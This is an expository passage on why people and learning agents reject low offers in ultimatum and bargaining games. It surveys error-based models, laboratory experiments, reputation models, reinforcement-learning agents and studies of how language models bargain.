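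All of these rules select the equal split when both sides have identical linear payoffs, but they select different divisions when the two sides value the crop differently. Suppose landlords get a payoff of 20*s* from a share *s*, and tenants get 10√(1 − *s*) from the remainder. The table shows which solution each error rule selects for populations of equal size. Hwang and colleagues credit the demand-game results for logit errors to Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017).

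| Errors | Demand game | Contract game | Landlords' share in the contract game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely, any direction | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62% |
| Equally likely, intentional | Nash | Nash | 67% |
| Logit, any direction | Nash | Logit solution | 56% |
| Logit, intentional | More equal than Nash | Egalitarian | 39% |

Changing only the assumption about errors can move the landlords' share from 67% to 39%. The demand game is less sensitive to this assumption, and three of the four rules lead to the Nash solution there.

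The logit solution was new and, oddly, can give a side less when that side's payoffs rise. If both sides have linear payoffs with a maximum of 10, each gets 5. If landlords' payoffs all rise by a tenth, so that their maximum is 11, they get only about 4.7. This happens because, under this rule, conventions that favour landlords usually collapse when some of the poorer tenants ask for nothing by mistake. A higher maximum makes landlords quicker to abandon the convention in the hope of getting everything.

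The results under logit errors also depend on the scale of payoffs. Doubling all of one side's payoffs makes its errors rarer and shifts the outcome, but the same change has no effect when errors are equally likely. The egalitarian prediction therefore makes sense only if a unit of payoff influences both sides' behaviour equally.

### Which errors do people make?

Hwang and colleagues tested these assumptions with 100 students in Hong Kong. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played 200 periods of a contract game with five contracts. Participants saw their own payoff from each contract and how many people on the other side had chosen it in the previous period. They did not know the other side's payoffs, so they could not simply apply a norm of fairness from outside the laboratory.

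More than 90% of choices were best replies, and every session converged on a convention. Of the 1,012 errors (choices that were not best replies), 844 (83%) were attempts to get more. If errors had been spread evenly over the other four contracts, about 62% would have aimed higher, because people with poor contracts have more ways to aim higher than lower. The excess came mostly from people who were doing badly. On the side that did worse under the contract reached most often, 97% of errors were attempts to get more, compared with 75% under an even spread. The side it favoured made few errors, and their direction was close to random.

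The rate of errors also depended on payoffs. At that contract, the disadvantaged side departed from its best reply 11% of the time and the favoured side 2%. Hwang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on two-strategy games, by Lim and Neary and by Mäs and Nax, in which people who were doing relatively badly also made most of the errors. We can't tell from the contract game whether the poorer side errs more because it has less to lose or because it has more to gain, since both are true. The upward direction of its errors suggests that hope of a better deal plays some part.

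These findings favour the logit rule with intentional errors, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that the egalitarian solution is the most likely of the four to become the long-run norm. Only one session settled on the egalitarian contract, while three settled on the Nash contract and one on the contract that matched both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and logit solutions. However, 200 periods are too few to show which convention would last longest, so these results do not contradict the theory.

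In three pilot sessions, participants could see the other side's payoffs, and all three groups reached the egalitarian contract within a few periods. That is much too fast for rare errors to have selected it. Hwang and colleagues think these participants probably brought a norm of equal payoffs with them.

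## Do errors explain how people play?

The students in the Hong Kong experiment erred more often when an error cost them less. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes that everyone errs in this way. Each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, given how often the others choose theirs. Akdeniz and van Veelen used QRE to test whether people who reject low offers might be selfish but bad at working out what earns them the most money.

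Players can reach a QRE without calculating it. They can choose the action that looks best based on a slightly inaccurate idea of what each one earns, or they can adjust their behaviour in small steps that usually go in the more profitable direction.

### Selfish responders who decide offer by offer

Let the pie be 1 and suppose that the responder sees an offer of *x*. She earns *x* if she accepts and nothing if she rejects. Under the logit rule, she accepts with probability

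P(accept) = e^(λx) / (1 + e^(λx))

Here λ is the rationality parameter, the inverse of the noise level η in the contract game. When λ is 0, the responder accepts any offer half of the time. When λ is above 0, she accepts any positive offer more than half of the time, and as λ grows, she accepts almost all of them. She accepts an offer of zero half of the time whatever λ is, because accepting and rejecting leave her equally well off.

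The proposer earns 1 − *x* if she accepts, so he has to weigh a larger share against a greater chance of rejection. His average payoff is highest when

λ(1 − x) = 1 + e^(λx)

When λ is 2, both sides equal 2 at *x* = 0, so the best offer is zero. The best offer is also zero for any smaller λ, because such noisy responders hardly react to a better offer. When λ is 4, responders react strongly enough that an offer of about 0.20 is the most profitable.

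| λ | Proposer's best offer | Chance that the responder accepts it | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 84% | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 93% | 0.19 |

The best offer peaks at about 0.22, when λ is close to 6. As λ rises further, it falls towards 0, because responders who rarely err will accept almost any offer. The average offer is higher than the best one because proposers err too, and there is more room to err above a low offer than below it.

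At some λ between 2 and 4, selfish proposers would offer 40% of the pie on average, as people do. But this match is no more informative than the one that weak selection produced, because enough noise will raise the average offer to any value up to one half. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore tested how responders react to each offer.

### Selfish responders who choose a minimum in advance

Some experimenters ask the responder to state her minimum acceptable offer before she knows the actual offer. Another version of QRE describes this choice. A responder with a minimum of 0.3 earns less than one with a minimum of 0.2 only if an offer between the two arrives. When such offers are rare, the two minimums earn almost the same, so she chooses between them almost at random. Gale and colleagues reason similarly when they make noise depend on the stakes.

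In this version, minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 1 when λ is 0, so an offer of *x* succeeds with probability *x* and earns the proposer *x*(1 − *x*) on average. The best offer is then 1/2. It falls steadily as λ rises, whereas in the offer-by-offer version it starts at 0, rises and then falls again.

A higher minimum can never earn a selfish responder more than a lower one, so 0 should be the most common minimum, and each higher minimum should be rarer than the one below it.

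### What responders do

To test the offer-by-offer version, Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled 1,496 decisions from experiments in which responders saw the offer before they answered. They left out the largest-stakes treatments in three of the studies, though including them made little difference. They then fitted two curves. The first was the QRE formula, whose only free parameter is λ. The second added an intercept, which lets the chance of accepting an offer of zero differ from one half.

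The intercept was negative and improved the fit considerably (p < 0.001). The table shows the acceptance rates that the two fitted curves imply.

| Offer | Selfish responders who err (λ = 4.8) | Curve with an intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 94% |

The curves are nearly the same for generous offers but differ for low ones. In the better-fitting curve, responders reject offers below about 14% of the pie more than half the time. Selfish responders who make mistakes would not do this at any noise level.

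The test has some weaknesses. More than a third of the decisions come from a single experiment in which the same people played repeatedly, so the observations are not all independent and the p-value is too low. The estimate for an offer of zero also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Differences in how noisy people are would not explain acceptance rates below one half, though, because if each selfish responder accepts a positive offer more than half of the time, a mixture of them must do so as well. Akdeniz and van Veelen also found acceptance rates below one half for low offers in experiments where responders committed in advance.

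They tested the other version on about 2,500 responders from eight studies that recorded minimums. Fewer responders had a minimum below 0.25 than above 0.25 and up to 0.5. The ranges are equally wide, so the lower one would contain more people if higher minimums were always rarer. A preference for round numbers does not obviously explain the result, because each range contains three multiples of 0.1.

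Proposers come closer to what a theory of errors predicts. Against the fitted curve with an intercept, the most profitable offer is about 0.33, which earns 0.54 on average, while an offer of 0.4 earns about 0.525. A selfish proposer who offers 0.4 instead of 0.33 therefore loses only about 1.5% of the pie, and such a small error would be hard to learn to avoid. An offer of 0.1, by contrast, earns less than 0.39. The generosity of the average offer is thus mostly a sensible response to the threat of rejection, which itself still needs explaining.

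### Why other models of noise have the same problem

The shape of the distribution is evidence against other models as well as QRE. In the models of Gale and colleagues and of Rand and colleagues, rejecting an offer always lowers the responder's payoff, and responders who reject exist only because mutation keeps creating them. Selection or learning removes responders with high minimums faster, so high minimums end up rarer than low ones. More noise raises the average minimum, but neither more noise nor local mutations make high minimums more common than low ones.

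Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that no model can explain human rejections if rejecting brings only losses. This is slightly too strong, because it assumes that errors do not favour middling minimums. If people who erred usually set a minimum of 40% of the pie, and learning removed these errors slowly, a peak could form there. But that peak would come entirely from an assumption about how people err, and Akdeniz and van Veelen raised the same objection to global mutation.

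A modeller could also assume that people err more in response to offers they rarely see. Responders might then reject a rare high offer more often than a common low one, but they would still accept any positive offer at least half the time if people who err are equally likely to accept or reject. In the minigame, too, more than half of responders would accept a low offer at the attractor that preserves the threat.

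Rejection rates also change when the money at stake stays the same. Blount (1995) found that they depend on whether a person or a computer made the offer, and Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that they depend on what else the proposer could have offered. A responder who rejects 20% of the pie loses the same amount in every case, so if the frequency of an error depended only on its cost, these changes should have had no effect.

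### Are the experiments too short?

All of this assumes that people in laboratories have already reached an equilibrium, which Gale and colleagues never claimed. If people are still following the norms they brought with them, a newcomer's minimum reflects the bargains she is used to, and we can infer little from the distribution of minimums about where learning leads.

There is independent evidence that people's standards depend on their experience. Herz and Taubinsky (2014), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, showed experimentally that buyers used to high prices were more likely to see high prices as fair than buyers used to low ones. Differences between societies also suggest this. When Henrich and colleagues compared 15 populations, the offer that would earn a proposer the most was relatively high in the two American ones, which means that many responders there had high minimums. Akdeniz and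 van Veelen accept that experiments with Western participants may therefore set the target for a model a little too high.

This defence protects the long-run theory from the test, but if the minimums come from habits learned in other bargains, noise in the ultimatum game does not explain them. It can only explain why players don't unlearn them quickly.

*Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) tries to explain how people play by comparing three games in which one player gets almost everything in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In one of them, the ultimatum game, people in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States had played ten rounds, with a new opponent each time. Proposers divided 1,000 tokens, and a selfish proposer facing selfish responders would have kept at least 995. In the first round, proposers in every country most often kept 500. By the tenth, the most common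 choice was still 500 in Slovenia and the United States, but it had risen to 600 in Israel, and in Japan the most common choices were 550 and 600.

In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, each made an offer to one seller, who could accept or reject the highest. The first offers varied widely. By the tenth round, between almost 40% and over 70% of offers, depending on the country, were at the highest possible prices, as in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. A buyer who offered little earned nothing because another buyer outbid him, so the result did not depend on the seller's willingness to reject low offers.

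The third was the Best Shot game, in which people come close to subgame-perfect play. They approached it faster when they knew the other side's payoffs than when they knew only their own, which is surprising if the main obstacle to unequal outcomes is that people can see the inequality.

Roth and Erev tried to reproduce these patterns with simulated players who follow a simple rule. Each player has a number, called a propensity, for every strategy. She chooses a strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total, then adds the payoff she receives to its propensity. If two strategies each have a propensity of 500, a payoff of 500 raises the chance of repeating the strategy that earned it from 50% to 67%. Later, when both propensities are 5,000, the same payoff raises the chance only to about 52%. Learning is therefore fast at first and then slows down, as it does in psychological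 experiments.

This rule makes responders slow to stop rejecting low offers. Suppose a proposer offers 100 tokens and asks to keep 900. If the responder accepts, her propensity to accept that offer rises by only 100. If she rejects it, the proposer's propensity to make it again doesn't rise at all, whereas a proposer who asks to keep 500 and is accepted becomes more likely to repeat that offer, because its propensity rises by 500. Proposers can therefore learn to stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them.

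The simulated players quickly reached the subgame-perfect equilibrium in the market and Best Shot games from a wide range of starting points. They did not in the ultimatum game, where the outcome depended on where they started. When Roth and Erev started the simulations from the first-round behaviour in each country, the simulated paths diverged in much the same way as the real ones. Several variations of the rule led to different outcomes in the very long run, some subgame-perfect and some not even equilibria, but they gave similar predictions for the period when learning begins to slow down.

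This is the best evidence for the view that slow learning shapes what experimenters see. One simple rule, without any concern for fairness, accounts for quick convergence in two games and the lack of it in a third. But the predictions are too similar for ten rounds of data to show which long-run theory is correct. The rule also does not explain why people initially demanded half of the pie, because Roth and Erev took the first-round choices from the data.

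### Do responders learn to accept?

If rejecting is a mistake, responders should make it less often as they gain experience. But they see few low offers, so an experiment can easily miss any learning. *Learning (not) to yield* (Avrahami, Güth and colleagues, 2013) points out that whether repeated play moves towards the selfish outcome or a fair one depends on which player gives way.

Slonim and Roth's *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (1998) reports an experiment in the Slovak Republic in which the largest stakes were 25 times the smallest. Stakes had only a small effect on people who were new to the game. Over the whole experiment, responders rejected less often when more money was at stake, and proposers in the high-stakes games slowly lowered their offers as they gained experience. The direction of these effects fits a theory of costly errors. However, rejection rates stayed about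 the same from round to round at both low and high stakes, so there was little sign that responders were learning.

List and Cherry (2000), in *Learning to Accept in Ultimatum Games*, suspected that earlier experiments had produced too few low offers to detect whether responders learn to accept them. They designed an experiment that produced many more, and responders did learn to accept them, but only when enough money was at stake. In models of noisy learning, the threat of rejection also disappears when low offers are common and the stakes are high enough, but ordinary ultimatum experiments rarely meet either condition.

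Evidence from standard games suggests otherwise. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and to reject low ones. A responder who learned only from her own earnings would have no reason to reject low offers more often, because each rejection earns her nothing.

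Cooper and Dutcher also found that responders were less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger, even though the previous offer came from someone else and did not affect what they would earn by accepting the new one. Responders seem to have judged the new offer against what they had recently received, much as the buyers in Herz and Taubinsky's experiment judged prices. Of the theories that Cooper and Dutcher compared, preferences for reciprocity, in which people want to reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, fit the data best, and adaptive learning fit less well.

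Abbink, Bolton and Sadrieh (2001), in *Adaptive Learning versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining*, tried to separate learning from the wish to punish by comparing punishment and reward versions of the game. In the working paper, Abbink, Bolton and colleagues (1996) reported patterns that punishment could explain but learning alone could not. Play also differed systematically between the versions from the first round, and these early differences affected later play. A full theory therefore has to explain both how people start and how they change, which Roth and Erev's did not.

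These results are compatible if people do want to punish low offers but stop when punishing costs them too much. Learning would then explain why the threat of punishment weakens when punishing is expensive, and the desire to punish would explain why the threat exists and why it can grow stronger when punishing costs little. This still doesn't explain why people would want to punish if doing so always costs them money.

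### When it pays to be known as someone who rejects

In 2000, Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund proposed an answer based on reputation. In their model, rejecting an offer still costs the responder money, but a responder known to be willing to reject offers gets better ones.

Each player has a usual offer and a minimum they will accept. Before making an offer, a proposer sometimes learns what the responder has accepted in the past. If she once accepted less than his usual offer, he offers her only that lower amount. Proposers also occasionally try a slightly lower offer than usual, which reveals who would accept it. A responder who accepts a low offer therefore risks getting more of them.

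The two-offer minigame shows how much this changes. Suppose that proposers recognise a responder's plan in a share *s* of games. They then make her a low offer if she would accept it and a high one if she would not. In the remaining games they offer high, except for a fraction *e* who offer low by mistake. The average payoffs are

rejecter: 2 − 2e(1 − s)

accepter: 2 − s − e(1 − s)

The rejecter earns more whenever *s* is larger than *e*(1 − *s*). If one offer in a hundred is a mistake, proposers need to recognise responders in only about one game in a hundred. Even rare recognition can outweigh the small loss from being ready to reject, so sustaining the threat no longer requires responders' errors.

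The threat is much harder to establish where it does not yet exist. If all unrecognised responders receive low offers, an accepter always earns 1, while a rejecter earns 2 when proposers recognise her and nothing otherwise. The rejecter earns more on average only if proposers recognise her more than half of the time. The transition is more gradual when offers and minimums can change in small steps.

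Akdeniz and van Veelen simulated such a gradual version. They assumed a fixed probability that the proposer knows the responder's minimum, rather than modelling reputation. Proposers could evolve either to ignore a known minimum or to match it, even when it was higher than their usual offer. If proposers never know the minimum, the model is the same as their version of Rand and colleagues' model with local mutations, and offers and minimums are low. As the probability of knowing it increases, the average minimum rises. Offers made without knowing the minimum rise too, because a responder who is committed to rejecting low offers also rejects them when the proposer doesn't know about the commitment.

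If proposers always know the minimum a responder will accept, the responder in effect makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and the proposer does best to accept any demand that leaves him something. People don't usually offer more than half of the pie, so the model needs some limit on responders' power. One possible limit is that proposers can commit themselves too. If responders could see the most a proposer was willing to offer, the proposer would regain the advantage.

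This account fits several findings that errors do not explain. Selection no longer always favours a lower minimum, so an intermediate minimum can be more common than zero. The account also gives a committed responder reason to care whether the proposer was responsible for a low offer, because a threat can only influence someone who has a choice. But the frequency of recognition is a free parameter, like the strength of selection in Rand and colleagues' model, and a modeller can obtain a wide range of averages by adjusting it. The account therefore needs separate evidence that people can tell who is likely to reject.

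In an experiment that van Leeuwen and colleagues published in 2018, people used facial cues to predict with some success who would reject an offer. Responders with high minimums want others to know, while those with low minimums would rather hide it. Akdeniz and van Veelen treat recognition as fixed, but these incentives would probably make it evolve too.

In most laboratory experiments, the proposer cannot recognise the responder or learn her history. A committed responder would still reject a low offer, because her commitment would be of little use if she could drop it whenever she was anonymous. Supporters of this account therefore agree with Gale and colleagues that people bring their readiness to reject from outside the laboratory. The two sides disagree about whether that readiness was an error that learning had not yet removed or a trait that had benefited the people who had it.

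### Could rejecting pay without recognition?

Two other models produce fair offers even though players don't recognise each other. Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, simulated 100 players whose offspring inherit their strategies with small random changes. Offers and the minimums players would accept both fell close to zero when they could change separately, but the population moved close to an even split when every player had to offer exactly the minimum they would accept.

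The reason is the same one that favoured Ann over Bob. When the lower offer is refused, the person who made it loses more than the person who refused it. This advantage disappears as the split approaches one half. People don't follow such a strict rule, since on average they offer more than they demand. But Page and Nowak report that fairness evolves even if only a small fraction of players follow the rule.

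In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) let preferences evolve instead of strategies. Everyone in their model acts rationally, but some people enjoy rejecting unfair offers. How much people reproduce depends only on how much of the pie they get, not on this enjoyment. The pie has size 2, and the proposer can offer either half of it or a small amount ε. Players know how many people of each type there are, but not which type they are facing.

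Suppose all proposers offer ε in a group of *N* people who all play one another in both roles. A person who rejects low offers loses ε in every game as a responder. As a proposer, she faces one fewer rejecter than the others do, because she never plays herself, so she earns (2 − ε)/(*N* − 1) more per game than they do. This gain is larger than the loss when *N* is below 2/ε. If ε is 0.1, she gains about 0.21 and loses 0.1 in a group of 10, but she gains only about 0.07 in a group of 30.

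In a large population divided into groups that split when they grow too big, the same limit applies to each group. Huck and Oechssler proved that if every group stays smaller than 2/ε and mutations are very rare, proposers almost always make the fair offer in the long run. If groups can be larger, some may settle on fair offers and others on low offers that everyone accepts.

The limit on group size is loose for tiny offers and strict for the offers that people often reject in experiments. An offer of 1% of the pie corresponds to an ε of 0.02, which allows groups of up to 99 people. For an offer of 20%, ε is 0.4 and the group must have fewer than five members. Living in small groups could therefore have given people a taste for refusing tiny offers, but it explains less convincingly why so many people refuse 20%.

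## What do artificial agents learn to offer and reject?

Artificial agents have no preference for refusing low offers unless their designers or training data give them one. Experiments with them can therefore test more cleanly than experiments with people whether learning alone can sustain a threat to refuse. The answer depends a good deal on whether the agents play the same partner repeatedly and on the kind of noise in their training.

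### How the agents learn

Reinforcement-learning agents learn the ultimatum game by playing it many times. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates (Q-values) of what each action will earn in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient agent has adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine the probability of each action. After each batch of games, training changes the parameters to make actions with better payoffs more likely. This training is on-policy if the agent learns only from games played with its current behaviour.

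Noise can enter in several places. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to explore in Q-learning. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the actions it rates higher. Policy-gradient training often adds an entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable choices, so that the agent doesn't settle on one action too early. Designers can also add random shocks to the parameters, or shrink them all slightly at every step (weight decay).

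For an unexecuted threat, it matters whether the noise affects the reply to an offer that nobody makes.

| Source of noise | When it acts on the reply to a low offer | Effect on that reply |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy exploration | Only when a low offer arrives | Occasional random replies |
| Softmax temperature | Only when a low offer arrives | The worse reply keeps some probability |
| Entropy bonus | Only when a low offer arrives | Pull towards equal probabilities |
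| Random shocks to parameters | Always | Drift in either direction |
| Weight decay | Always | Pull towards equal probabilities |

### Rare tests and constant noise

These rules imply a prediction for the minigame. It is an inference from the rules themselves, not a finding from any of the experiments.

Let *q* be the share of offers that are low, and suppose the responder accepts a low offer with probability *y* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a parameter that training adjusts. When θ is 0, it accepts half of the time. Accepting earns 1 more than rejecting, but only when a low offer arrives, so the average payoff rises with θ at the rate *q·y*(1 − *y*). An entropy bonus of strength β pulls θ back towards 0. The agent collects this bonus only for replies it actually makes, so the pull also contains the factor *q*. On average, training therefore changes θ in proportion to

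q · y(1 − y) · (1 − βθ)

The share of low offers multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how fast θ moves but not where it stops, which is θ = 1/β. If β is 0.1, the responder ends up accepting 99.995% of low offers, however rare they are. Acceptance would stay below 2/3 only if β were above 1.44. At β = 1.44, the bonus for a completely random reply equals the value of the low offer.

The end point lies on the same curve as the choices of selfish responders who make errors and decide on each offer separately, with λ equal to 1/β. A softmax Q-learner also reaches this curve, with its temperature replacing β. An ε-greedy responder that has learned to accept rejects only when it explores, and then only half the time, so ε would have to be at least 2/3 to deter low offers.

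The threat can still take a long time to disappear. With a step size of 0.1 and a negligible bonus, acceptance takes about 2,900 games to rise from 1/2 to 2/3 if one offer in a hundred is low, and about 290,000 games if one in ten thousand is low. A researcher who stops training before then may mistake a slowly weakening threat for a stable one.

Weight decay can change the end point. Suppose it pulls θ towards 0 in every game, whatever the offer, with strength κ. Without an entropy bonus, θ then stops where

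κθ = q · y(1 − y)

Now the share of low offers matters. If they are rare, θ stays near 0 and the responder accepts only slightly more than half of them. Acceptance stays below 2/3 as long as κ is greater than about 0.32*q*, so if one offer in a thousand is low, a κ of about 0.00032 is enough. Responders' errors play the same role in the noisy replicator equations. They also act in games without low offers, and they can preserve the threat of rejection if responders are noisy enough compared with proposers. In both models, the threat can still collapse if low offers become too common.

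Random shocks to the parameters don't protect the threat to reject low offers in this way, because they raise the probability of accepting such offers as often as they lower it. Once that probability exceeds 2/3, low offers become more common and learning completes the shift to accepting them.

The calculation uses a separate parameter for the reply to each offer. In a neural network, the same parameters influence the replies to many offers, so a responder that learns to accept high offers may also become more likely to accept low ones, even if it never receives any. The calculation also assumes that the responder can't benefit from how its rejection affects the partner's next offer.

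### Two agents that keep meeting

Most Q-learning studies of the ultimatum game drop that last assumption. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, had two agents play each other for 100 million rounds and take turns as proposer. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the pie, and the responder chose one of the same values as its minimum. Each agent could base its choice on what both had done in the previous round, and each explored with probability 0.01. After a round, an agent updated the Q-value of its action *a* in situation *s*:

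Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (payoff + γ · highest Q-value in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ determines how much future payoffs count.

When α was 0.1 and γ was 0.9, the agents mostly offered and demanded half of the pie. When γ was 0.1, only the low split remained. The even split was almost universal when the low offer was 0.1, but its share fell to about 80% at 0.25 and to about half at 0.45.

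A responder gains from rejecting a low offer only if it gives enough weight to future rounds. With γ at 0.9, a responder that receives 0.3 in every round has a discounted total of 3. If it rejects once and the proposer then offers 0.5 in every later round, its total is 4.5. With γ at 0.1, the same rejection lowers the total from 0.33 to 0.06. The totals with and without the rejection are equal at γ = 0.6. In a version with more exploration, Zheng and colleagues found the two splits about equally common when γ was 0.6 and α was 0.12, though the close match with this calculation may be partly luck.

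A single rejection rarely changes what a proposer offers. At γ = 0.9, a proposer whose offers of 0.3 always succeed values that offer at 7 and an offer of 0.5 at 5. With α = 0.1, one rejection lowers the first value only to 6.75. This fits Zheng and colleagues' observation that pairs settled on one outcome or the other early and that later exploration rarely changed an established preference.

The drift that weakens threats in the minigame occurs here too. While the proposer offers 0.5, the responder earns the same whether its minimum is 0.3 or 0.5, and exploration sometimes leads it to adopt the lower one. The proposer then learns that 0.3 is enough. In the minigame, nothing would bring the high offer back, but here a responder that values future payoffs has a reason to demand 0.5 again. Zheng and colleagues found a small net flow of play around this loop, from the even split to the low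 one and back.

After about 60,000 rounds, responders accepted nearly every offer. Those that had settled on a minimum of 0.5 still rejected lower offers, but they rarely received any. A settled proposer that explores once in 100 rounds, picking one of three offers at random, offers 0.3 only once in 300 rounds.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising long-run reward is enough to explain fairness, without outside factors such as reputation. But each of their agents remembers what its partner did in the previous round and meets that partner again, so rejection serves much the same function as reputation. Their larger version, with 50 agents in a line, keeps this feature, because each agent has a separate Q-table for each of its two neighbours. The results are therefore better evidence about long-running relationships than about why people reject offers from strangers they will not meet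 again.

The review by Zheng and colleagues describes a second study, in which agents on a two-dimensional grid interact repeatedly with their neighbours and learn whether to raise, lower or keep their offers and the minimums they accept. Fairness was again higher when agents valued past experience and future rewards. The review gives no rejection rate for the end of training. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other models of limited rationality might reproduce the same human patterns, and that researchers have not yet tested the principles of reinforcement learning directly enough in behavioural experiments.

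### A reward for equal payoffs

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave agents fairness as a second objective. The researchers kept the three offers and set α to 0.1, γ to 0.9 and exploration to 0.01. The same two agents met in every round, but their roles were fixed. Both received a fairness reward *r* whenever their payoffs were equal. Each agent kept one Q-table for money and another for fairness, and chose its actions using a weighted sum of the two, with weight ω on fairness.

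With no weight on fairness, the agents chose the even split about 85% of the time. As the weight increased, proposers eventually offered half almost every time, but responders' behaviour changed direction twice. The table shows the results for a fairness reward of 0.2.

| Weight on fairness (ω) | Proposers' offers | Responders' minimums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly 0.5, sometimes 0.3 | Mostly 0.5, sometimes 0.3 |
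| 0.5 | 0.5 | More often 0.3 than 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | More often 0.5 than 0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to competition between the two objectives, and a single-round calculation is consistent with this. At ω = 0.5, the proposer's own fairness reward keeps its offer at 0.5, so the responder no longer needs to threaten rejection. If exploration produces an offer of 0.3, the responder gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for accepting and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for rejecting, since two payoffs of zero also count as equal. At ω = 0.8, it gets 0.06 for accepting and 0.16 for rejecting. The responder therefore has a reason to give up the threat at the middle weight, while at the high weight the fairness reward gives it a reason to reject.

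In another version, the proposer maximised only its own payoff and knew only its own last offer. When the responder's fairness reward, or the weight on that reward, was low enough, both agents settled on the low split almost all the time, although γ was still 0.9. So a long time horizon doesn't guarantee that the threat of rejection will last, even with the same partner in every round. The proposer couldn't react directly to a rejection because it didn't know the responder's last choice, which probably made it harder for the responder to teach it to offer more. Fair splits returned when the responder alone had a strong enough fairness objective.

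### Fairness copied from text

Language models can reject low offers without having learned from a game, because they train on text that people wrote, including accounts of ultimatum experiments. An early study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), asked models to predict how named people would respond to offers from a total of $10. The largest model nearly always accepted half or more and rarely accepted 10% or less, as people do. The size of the offer did not affect how often smaller models accepted.

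*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models reject unfair offers more often after researchers induce sadness or disgust. Human experiments have found the same effect, and the paper suggests that models may show it because it is so well described in their training data.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) varied the points models earned for rejecting an offer, to distinguish copying from calculation. Twelve models received offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100. In one version, rejecting earned nothing, so accepting was always better. In the other, rejecting earned 40 points, so a model maximizing its points would reject any offer below 40.

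In the second version, where rejection paid 40 points, only R1-Distill set the most profitable threshold. It was also the only model trained in step-by-step reasoning. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B had no threshold when rejection paid nothing. When rejection paid 40, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was closer to the human one than to the profitable one. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejection paid 40. Two other models rejected nearly every offer even when rejection paid nothing.

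A rejection rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a language model has a preference, a memorised rule or no consistent response to the offer. The models' own offers don't show this either. Their averages ranged from 20% to 60% of the pie, and only one matched the human average of 40%. Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so the most capable current models may do better. The result about reasoning also depends on a single model.

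In other bargaining games, language models may rarely reject offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. The Bayesian agents often rejected offers to seek a larger gain, while the language models accepted most offers.

Behaviour can also change over a series of games without further training. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of language-model agents played ten rounds of the ultimatum game. The average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9, yet rejections peaked at 19% in round 7 and then dropped to about 2%. Responders seem to have become more willing to accept low offers. The paper calls this pattern consistent with repeated human play, but in the four-country experiment that Roth and Erev later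 simulated, the most common offers in round ten were still at least 40% of the pie. It is also hard to tell whether the agents learned from the payoffs or followed a story about bargaining familiar from their training text.

### What sampling temperature changes

Sampling temperature alone can change how often a language model rejects offers, but it can't weaken the model's threat to reject over time. Existing tests suggest that temperature has a modest effect on bargaining. *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024) simulated ultimatum responders at five temperatures and found acceptance curves with the same general shape and slight differences. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) tested several games at temperatures from 0 to 1. Scores ranged from 67.0 to 72.8 in Divide the Dollar, a game of dividing a fixed sum, and from 10.7 to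 41.2 in a public goods game.

The same temperature can also produce very different amounts of noise in different models. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured how often models gave the less common of their two answers across repeats of the same prompt in matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player can lose to an opponent who notices the pattern. As the temperature increased from 0.25 to the highest value in the analysis, this rate rose from 9.3% to 31.4% for Qwen3.8 but only from 1.5% to 6.9% for Gemma 4. A comparison of noisy proposers with noisy responders would therefore have to measure how much their choices vary.

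### Training language models to bargain

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) further trained GPT-4o on a small set of examples that followed either a self-interested or a moral utility function, which substantially changed how it played games. This shows that designers can instil a preference through examples, but it does not show which preferences a model would develop by playing for payoffs.

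*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer to the ultimatum game. It trains a proposer to negotiate over a sum of money with a responder that can accept, reject or make a counter-offer. The responder doesn't learn, so its willingness to reject can't decline, and this design can only show how a proposer adapts to a fixed responder.

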